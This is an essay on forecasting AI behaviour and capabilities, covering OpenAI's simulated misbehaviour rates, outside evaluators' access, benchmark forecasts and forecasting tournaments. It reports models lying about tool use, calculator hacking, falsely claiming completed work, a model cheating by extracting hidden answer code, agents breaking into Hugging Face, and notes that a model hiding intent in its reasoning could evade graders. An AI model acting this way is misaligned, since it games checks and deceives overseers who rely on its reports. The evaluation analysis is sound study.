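Invented facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking largely decided the comparison with "no change", because the likelihood score gives most weight to large errors on common behaviours. Without the invented-facts category, the simulation would have had the better average. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes its grader to flag invented facts where there are none. The registered hypothesis still failed, but because so few categories decided the result, the test is weak evidence about which method would win next time.

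Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation does better in the categories that matter, those where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It had a smaller error than the "no change" forecast in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, nobody knows before release which rates will change. Choosing the categories afterwards also puts the "no change" forecast at a disadvantage, because it is by definition wrong by at least 1.5× in all 11.

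They also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three model releases. Much of this correlation arises because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of "no change". The median error was about a factor of 1.5 for both.

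### The 92 percent headline

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for standard tests. The article didn't mention the comparison with "no change". The 92 percent is 12 correct predictions out of 13, each only about whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common.

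The 13 cases are the disallowed-content categories in which the rate changed by at least 1.5×, pooled over three transitions: GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Only four are from GPT-5.4. The team worked out its predictions for the other nine after the outcomes existed. Its predictions were right in all four GPT-5.4 cases, and those from Challenging Prompts were right in two.

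The simulation and Challenging Prompts were each right in seven of the nine GPT-5.4 categories that allow the comparison, including those that changed little. Across all three transitions, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Three of the six misses that produced the 54 percent figure were in extremism, where no model had ever failed on the Challenging Prompts. Challenging Prompts therefore predicted no change each time, which the team counted as wrong.

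The four correct answers for GPT-5.4 also come from the amended forecasts. The later figures can be compared with an earlier set of simulated rates for 11 categories, which OpenAI published in the system card on March 5. All rates are per 100,000 replies, and each arrow points from the GPT-5.2 rate to the GPT-5.4 rate.

| Category | System card, March 5 | Amended simulation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
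| Extremism | 0.0 → 0.9 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Hate | 27.1 → 20.1 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 5.0 | 7.3 → 7.9 | 7.2 → 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 19.8 → 22.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |

The card's figures give the correct direction of change only for extremism, one of the four categories. This isn't a clean test of the first registered forecasts, because OpenAI doesn't say that the card contains the same numbers. The measurements also changed, with GPT-5.2's hate rate listed as 27.1 in the card and 17.8 in the later paper. Comparing the card's GPT-5.4 figures with the paper's GPT-5.2 rates gives the correct direction for three of the four categories. The directional score is a poor headline result because it depends so heavily on which GPT-5.2 rates are used as the baseline.

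OpenAI concluded in the card that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to bring very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behaviour. Hate then roughly doubled and calculator hacking roughly tripled, but both stayed below 40 cases per 100,000 replies. OpenAI had not defined "very significant", so people could disagree about whether its forecast was right.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI left a much better record of this forecast than it did for GPT-4. Williams and colleagues give the address of the registration, the hypotheses, the scoring rule and the exact statistical tests. They report aggregate results for all three stages, describe both errors and list the forecast and outcome for every category. A reader can recalculate most of the comparisons above from those lists, but they use the corrected figures, so anyone who wants the original ones has to go to the registration.

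OpenAI was less careful in its announcement. It called the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" without mentioning the amendment after release. It also said the simulation did substantially better than the baselines for large changes, but omitted that it failed to beat the "no change" baseline overall.

Outsiders can't check the outcomes, because the conversations are private. They cover only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the team left out business customers, temporary chats, programmers' direct access to the model, and any conversation with an attached file. Readers also have to trust the team's statement that it didn't look at the outcomes before April 21. (The team did try its method on a public collection of chats, with less accurate results.)

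OpenAI's own model also did the grading. The team had validated the graders, but a consistent grading error would not show up in the scores. If a grader misses half of all lies in both the simulation and real use, the forecast can look accurate even though both rates are half what they should be. For deception, the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to identify its intent, so a model that hid its intent there could go undetected in both settings.

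An outside auditor could settle much of this by independently grading a sample of the conversations, and would not need to publish any of them.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI published more such forecasts in April 2026. It estimated from GPT-5.4's conversations that about 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would be marked as potential harassment. It called the method experimental and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. The card's passages on these forecasts contain no score for the earlier GPT-5.4 predictions, although the team had first looked at the outcomes of those predictions two days before the card's date.

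OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) forecasts rates of disallowed content for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. OpenAI expected about as much disallowed content as from GPT-5.5 on average, with a 40 percent rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of roughly 40 percent in harmful replies about mental health. OpenAI had also begun to test the simulation before release by having GPT-5.5 answer its own past conversations again and comparing the resulting rates with those from real use. The median error was 1.2×. This kind of check might have exposed the calculator-hacking problem in time, since it needs only the old model and its conversations.

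The same card should also have included scores for the GPT-5.5 forecasts. OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly validate them because it had changed the simulation so much that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the forecasts. It promised to prioritise such validation in future cards. Williams and colleagues had described how to avoid this problem by freezing the graders before release and running the same ones afterwards. By the June card, OpenAI had published forecasts for three successive models and scored those for one.

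## What outside evaluators can predict, with and without early access

OpenAI made the GPT-5.4 forecasts, and one of its models graded the outcomes. Outside evaluators could make forecasts that depend less on the developer, and several already test models before release. None appears to have publicly registered a prediction about a particular model before testing it. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks on their own, lists updates from 2023 to November 2026, and none of their titles mentions such a prediction.

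### Who tests models early, and on what terms

Apart from METR, the main outside testers are Apollo Research and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI named all four among its testers in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). OpenAI also said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints, or snapshots, of its o3 model and the versions it was preparing to launch.

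METR carried out 12 of the 15 model evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* in partnership with the developer. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers were not involved. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts free access and usage from the companies.

METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes one such partnership. OpenAI let METR run the final model and a "railfree" version and read the model's raw reasoning. It also supplied a guide to its coding harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk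 that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report.

Visits to a company's offices can be short. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The three outside researchers who investigated had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

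### How an evaluator could predict

An evaluator can make its first prediction before it receives the model, using its own results for the previous model and whatever the developer discloses about the new one. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the last model had a horizon of 10 hours and that horizons have been doubling every six months. For a successor that arrives t months later, the trend gives

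forecast = 10 × 2^(t/6) hours,

which is 20 hours after six months. If the developer discloses an unusually large training run, the evaluator might forecast 30. The trend serves as the baseline, so after several models the record would show whether the disclosed facts had improved the forecasts.

An evaluator with a checkpoint can follow Chan's procedure of running some tests and forecasting the results of the rest. It can also forecast numbers that only the developer will be able to measure, such as rates of misbehaviour after release. If the checkpoint is an early one, the evaluator has to allow for the training still to come.

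A forecast made with early access still depends on the developer, which chooses the evaluator, the checkpoint and the facts it discloses. METR based its conclusion that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A forecast made in the same way would partly repeat the developer's own view. If the developer must approve publication, it can also block forecasts that make its model look dangerous. An evaluator could avoid this by publishing its forecast before receiving any confidential information, but the forecast could not then use that information.

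Evaluators also have some control over the results they would be predicting. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's time horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust. An evaluator that had forecast 12 hours, or 300, could afterwards have claimed to be right by choosing the scoring rule that fit its forecast.

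Evaluators might also soften their forecasts to keep their access. There is some evidence that METR does not. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section on the risks of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR closer access than before.

### The promise to embed evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI development. The first step in his plan was to have independent evaluators work inside the company, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. He said evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*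 (2026).

OpenAI published its principles for assessors ten days later. They include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

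Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and said it would itself pay for the work. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

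On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

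OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo, Transluce (which studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models). Depending on the project, the four firms can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

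The OpenAI projects are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo has a team of six for four months. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

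Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Even so, assessors who can't read Slack and have a list of approved contacts have much less access than employees do.

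Staff may also be nervous about talking to evaluators. In the weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

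The reported terms deal with access and publication, and do not call for predictions. It would be easy to add them. Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give it away.

Apollo could give a probability for each claim before it looks at the evidence.

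METR could measure how much inside access helps by having two groups of its employees forecast the same test results for Anthropic's next model, then comparing their scores. One group would be the six employees embedded at Anthropic, and the other would be colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. According to Clubic, the embedded employees work separately, and those colleagues can't see their work. The embedded group would have to register its forecasts before seeing any results on those tests.

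### From release date to benchmark score

People without any access can forecast from public records. The method that researchers from Apollo and the MATS training programme used in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* needs release dates, past benchmark scores and Elo ratings from the website Chatbot Arena. It has two steps:

rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The researchers fit the first equation, a line, to the models that had the highest rating when they came out. They fit the second, an S-shaped curve, to all the models with scores on the benchmark. To forecast January 2026, they put the date into the first equation and the resulting rating into the second.

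In a back-test on older models, the forecasting method had a typical error (root mean square) of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve that predicted scores directly from dates. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the back-test is weak evidence of how accurate a forecast nearly a year ahead would be.

The forecasts for January 2026, published in early 2025, assumed either a simple harness ("low effort") or the best harnesses on public leaderboards ("high effort").

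| Benchmark | What it tests | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in existing software | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering, where 1 is the expert baseline | 0.73 | no forecast |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers give the SWE-bench figures as 55 and 85 percent.)

Anthropic reported a SWE-bench score of 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the highest that any developer had published by the new year. The high-effort forecast was about six points too high. The paper cites 62.2 percent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the best public result at the time of writing. The method clearly beat a simple forecast of no change from that figure, which would have been about 19 points too low.

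The low-effort forecast did much worse. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2 percent using only a command line and a file editor, a setup close to the researchers' own simple harness. That is 23 points above the forecast for January 2026. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic let the model reason at length, while the researchers' method left out gains from longer reasoning. They had warned that this might make their forecasts too low.

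The Cybench forecast is harder to judge because Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 ten attempts at each task. The model reportedly solved 76.5 percent of the Cybench tasks Anthropic ran, which is above the high-effort forecast of 66 percent, but a model will solve more tasks with ten attempts than with one. The researchers based their RE-Bench forecast on scores that METR had supplied for eight models. METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol gives time horizons but no RE-Bench score, so it can't be used to check that forecast.

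The researchers also forecast when scores on each benchmark would reach a given level. They expected the best SWE-bench score to reach 90 percent around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, the interval for matching the experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide reflects how uncertain the forecast was, but hardly any outcome could show it to be wrong.

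The method forecasts the best score at a given date, so an outsider predicting the score of a particular unreleased model has to assume that it will be at the frontier and guess when it will come out.

### Asking a language model

A forecaster can also describe a test to a language model and ask for the likely score. For *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) collected 2,290 results from published papers. For each result, they had a language model describe the task, data, prompts and scoring, with the benchmark's name and all results removed. The forecasting model then predicted the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

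GPT-5's mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and result, was 14.6 points on results from 2025, which came out after its training data ended. Guessing the average of all the 2025 results every time gave an error of 23.0. This baseline is demanding in one respect, because a real forecaster wouldn't know that average in advance. Most of the smaller models barely beat it.

GPT-5's error was 14.0 points on newly posted papers that search engines had not yet indexed. In a comparison on a smaller set of results, human experts had an error of 19.6 points and GPT-5 had an error of 13.6. GPT-5's error fell to as little as 9.9 points when it reported high confidence, so its reported confidence is of some use in judging how accurate a prediction is.

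Park and colleagues predicted how existing models would do on unfamiliar benchmarks. For an unreleased model, GPT-5 would have no published description to draw on, and it already did somewhat worse at predicting results for GPT-4o than for the older GPT-4. An error of 14 points is also large compared with the usual gain from one model to the next. Anthropic's two SWE-bench scores above differ by less than 4 points, so using the older score as the prediction would have given a much smaller error.

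The method is more promising for new tests, which have no earlier score to repeat. If an evaluator writes a private benchmark and predicts how a model will do on it, GPT-5's forecast from a one-page description could stand in for the poorly informed control group that Chan proposed. An evaluator that can't beat that forecast has shown little special understanding of the model under test.

### Simulating use with public conversations

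OpenAI's simulation of misbehaviour relies on private conversations. To test whether outsiders could use public data instead, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Users had agreed to share them in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in the new replies with the rates in real use.

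The forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of cases. That is better than guessing, which would be right about half the time, but too unreliable for deciding whether a new model is safer than the last.

The average combines categories with very different errors. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives a fuller account that adds two older models. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to tool use, including lying about tools, calculator hacking and false claims that work is complete. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting, so a model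 had few chances to misreport a long task.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI's grader uses to detect deception. When Williams and colleagues withheld it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

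Forecasters who use WildChat don't need private conversations, but they still have to run the model, which requires early access until the model is released. After release, anyone can make a forecast, and it may still be outcome-blinded because the company keeps the real rates private. Sheahan and Carroll used this approach to compare 15 models from four developers. Their ranking agreed closely with one from Petri, an auditing tool made by Anthropic, but they had no real-use data from the other companies to confirm either ranking.

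OpenAI's WildChat comparison was also not among the three hypotheses the team had registered for GPT-5.4. Nobody outside OpenAI has the data to repeat the comparison.

### What each method needs, and how far anyone has checked it

| Method | What the predictor needs | Check on outcomes unknown at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator without the model yet | Results for earlier models, and facts from the developer | No registered forecast |
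| Evaluator with a checkpoint | The model, and a set of tests it has not yet run | No registered forecast |
| Release date to rating to score | Public dates, ratings and past scores | One round of published forecasts, about six points off on SWE-bench with high effort and over 20 with low effort |
| Language model reading a description | A written description of the test | 14.0 points of error on newly posted papers, for existing models |
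| Simulation with WildChat | The ability to run the model, public conversations and a grader | No registered test; 2.44× error in OpenAI's own comparison |

The methods that need the least information have the best public record, largely because anyone can publish a forecast made from public data. Early access should produce better forecasts than a curve fitted to release dates, but there is no evidence yet that it does, because evaluators who have it publish their results without first recording what they expected.

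## Forecasting tournaments and platform questions, and how they turned out

Hundreds of people with no access to unreleased models have forecast AI progress in tournaments and surveys, and organisers have scored many of their answers. Most questions are about the best result any model will have achieved by a given date, so the answers describe the frontier as a whole rather than one company's next model.

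### How a tournament works

An organiser writes a question, such as "What will be the highest score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025?", and says what evidence will settle it. Entrants answer by a deadline, giving a probability for a yes-or-no question or a best guess for a numerical one. They sometimes add a range to a numerical guess, such as an 80 percent interval, which should contain the result four times out of five.

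The organiser then combines the forecasts, often by taking the median, or middle value. If five entrants forecast 30, 40, 45, 60 and 95 percent, the median is 45. It would still be 45 if the highest forecast were 70, so a few extreme forecasts hardly affect it. Once the outcome is known, the organiser scores the entrants and ranks them on a leaderboard. Some organisers also pay entrants. For example, the forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal cup whose human entrants share $5,000 in proportion to their points, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

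In a one-off survey for METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questioned 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting many kinds of events. One-off surveys are simple to score, but the answers go out of date.

On a platform such as Metaculus, people can revise their forecasts until the question closes, and the site publishes the crowd's running forecast. The accuracy of that forecast depends on when it is measured. A crowd forecast that looks very accurate on the closing day may have been badly wrong six months earlier, when an accurate one would have been more useful.

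FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions every month to the same group of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Because the members stay the same, FRI can tell whether they have changed their minds. In 2025 and again nine months later, it asked them to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

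### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Entrants predicted the best score on four benchmarks as of June 30 in each of the next four years, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each benchmark. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had created, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test with questions from school to postgraduate level.

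Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports the first results. The crowd had forecast a score of 12.7 percent on MATH, and the best result was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1 percent and the best result was about 68 percent. Both results were far into the upper tails of the crowd's distributions. Models did somewhat better than forecast at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat worse at classifying images altered to fool them.

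The MATH result came out on the day the question resolved. The best score before then was about 7 percent, so if Steinhardt had set the date one day earlier, the crowd's forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. When progress comes in jumps like this, the probability a forecaster puts on a jump matters more than their best guess, and the crowd put almost no probability on a jump this large.

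Part of the error came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a forecast could be. But Eli Lifland, one of the entrants, thought there was a 90 percent chance that the MATH result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, which used software without this limit. The 2022 MATH result was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

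Steinhardt registered his own forecasts and reasoning in July 2022. A year later, the best MATH score was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month but did worse, and the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

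Two results are too few to show that anyone is a good forecaster, but Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so he could check those too. He had predicted most of the sources of improvement on MATH, but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data and that the next record-holding model might have had less specialised training in mathematics than the previous one.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

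From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
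|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because better language models produced them all, so the table shows something closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

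Some of the superforecasters' error came from overlooking published news. Steinhardt notes that in the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55 percent, although Google's Minerva model reached 50 percent in the summer of 2022. The experts may have heard about Minerva sooner.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected cheaper green hydrogen and faster growth in carbon capture than actually occurred, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Individual forecasters did not beat a forecast of "no change" or one that extended the current trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that it beat "no change" but not that it beat the trend. Simple baselines do well on unlikely events and slow-moving quantities, which many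 of the questions concerned, but predicting "no change" for the MATH benchmark in 2022 would have been badly wrong.

FRI also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk, so a government couldn't use the leaderboard to decide whose warnings about AI to believe.

### The AI 2025 survey

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI, ran a public survey on how AI would progress in 2025. Entries closed on January 19, according to *Predict 2025 AI capabilities (by Sunday)* (2025). Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a research group that helped run the survey.

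Epoch counts 421 entrants, whom AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.60, or 0.61 after o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
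| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its hacking risk level to medium | Low | 60% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to high | Medium | 30% likely | Yes |
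| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | Medium | 40% likely | Void |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | Low | 65% likely | Yes |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The crowd's forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. The method that estimates scores from release dates and Elo ratings did about as well on SWE-bench and Cybench. Its high-effort forecasts for those two benchmarks were within a few points of the crowd's and wrong in the same direction.

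On SWE-bench the crowd barely beat the simplest baseline, which was to predict no change from o3's score of 71.7 percent. That baseline was off by about 9 points and the crowd by 7.

Only a few dozen entrants explained their Cybench forecasts. Some argued that the test was hard but did not extrapolate from past scores. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Entrants therefore had to forecast both what models could do and what companies would publish.

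The risk-level questions had the same complication, because OpenAI itself decides when to raise a level. *Predict 2025 AI capabilities* called it plausible that models would max out the hacking benchmark before OpenAI's board approved raising the risk level from low to medium. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, which left the persuasion question without an answer.

The crowd's clearest mistake about risk concerned weapons. OpenAI's "high" level covered giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and Epoch thinks GPT-5.2 met that condition. Many entrants had argued instead that models would struggle to invent a truly new threat. Epoch compares this mistake with a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much models would help people with biological work.

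The forecasts missed by the most on revenue. The organisers had supplied an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true annual rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year. Applying the forecast growth to the correct starting figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the error.

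A forecast of no change in public concern would have been far more accurate than the crowd's. The entrants cared a great deal about AI and probably overestimated how soon everyone else would care about it too.

Some entrants also gave 80 percent intervals. For a well-calibrated crowd, about 80 percent of these should contain the result. The share that did was 87 percent for both SWE-bench and RE-Bench, 70 percent for Cybench and 58 percent for revenue. The average over the seven numerical questions was about 77 percent, which is close to 80 but is limited evidence of good calibration. All the intervals for a question are scored against the same result, so the 900 intervals amount to only seven tests.

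### Late information and a judge who competed

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. By the organisers' count, 138 of the 413 entrants forecast before o3's results were known and 275 afterwards. (Epoch's total is slightly higher.) The announcement mattered most for FrontierMath, where the best score rose from 2 percent to about 24 percent.

Epoch reports that FrontierMath forecasts made before the announcement had a median around 30 percent below the eventual result, while those made afterwards had a median around 10 percent above it. The overall median of 40 percent was therefore accurate because it combined a group that was too low with one that was too high. With a different mix of early and late entrants, the same opinions would have produced a less accurate median.

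The late entrants also had an advantage on the leaderboard. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a staff member, came 41st overall and 8th among the early entrants. This means 7 early entrants (5 percent of that group) and 33 late ones (12 percent) ranked ahead of him. The organisers sensibly gave separate rankings. They could also have published each group's median for every question, or closed the survey before a major announcement they knew was coming.

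Lifland, who also works at the AI Futures Project, was in charge of deciding the outcomes and chose the scoring method. He also took part, and agreed to stay anonymous on the leaderboard. He therefore could not win public credit through his own rulings, but readers couldn't check whether those rulings had favoured his forecasts.

Several of the outcomes required judgment. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and untested newer models might have done better. The OSWorld result rose from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after Epoch published its review. The figure for public concern depended on which months the judge averaged. Nothing suggests that Lifland, who was both judge and entrant, decided any of these unfairly, but the organisers could have removed the doubt by appointing a judge who hadn't entered or by publishing his forecasts with the results.

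The organisers repeated the survey for 2026, with entries due by January 25. It again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. Its questions are about the whole year, so the organisers can't fully score it until the year ends.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

LEAP's members disagree widely. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. The panel's median can therefore make its members seem more certain and more in agreement than they are.

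In late 2025, FRI asked the panel to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. FRI reported this in its own summary of the survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

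However, a reader pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Each of the four leading models before it had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that solves 14 percent of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 right about one time in 20. The forecast was probably too low, but the benchmark is too small to tell by how much.

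The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about METR's time horizon in April and May 2026, this time using the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

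Unless METR revises that estimate, the public's median was already too low with more than seven months to go. The experts' median will also be too low if the best model improves by another 20 minutes. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months, which was roughly the long-run trend. The experts seem to have extended that trend, and Mythos brought most of the gain they expected in under three weeks. The survey closed on May 11, so the last respondents could have known about Mythos, just as AI 2025's late entrants knew about o3.

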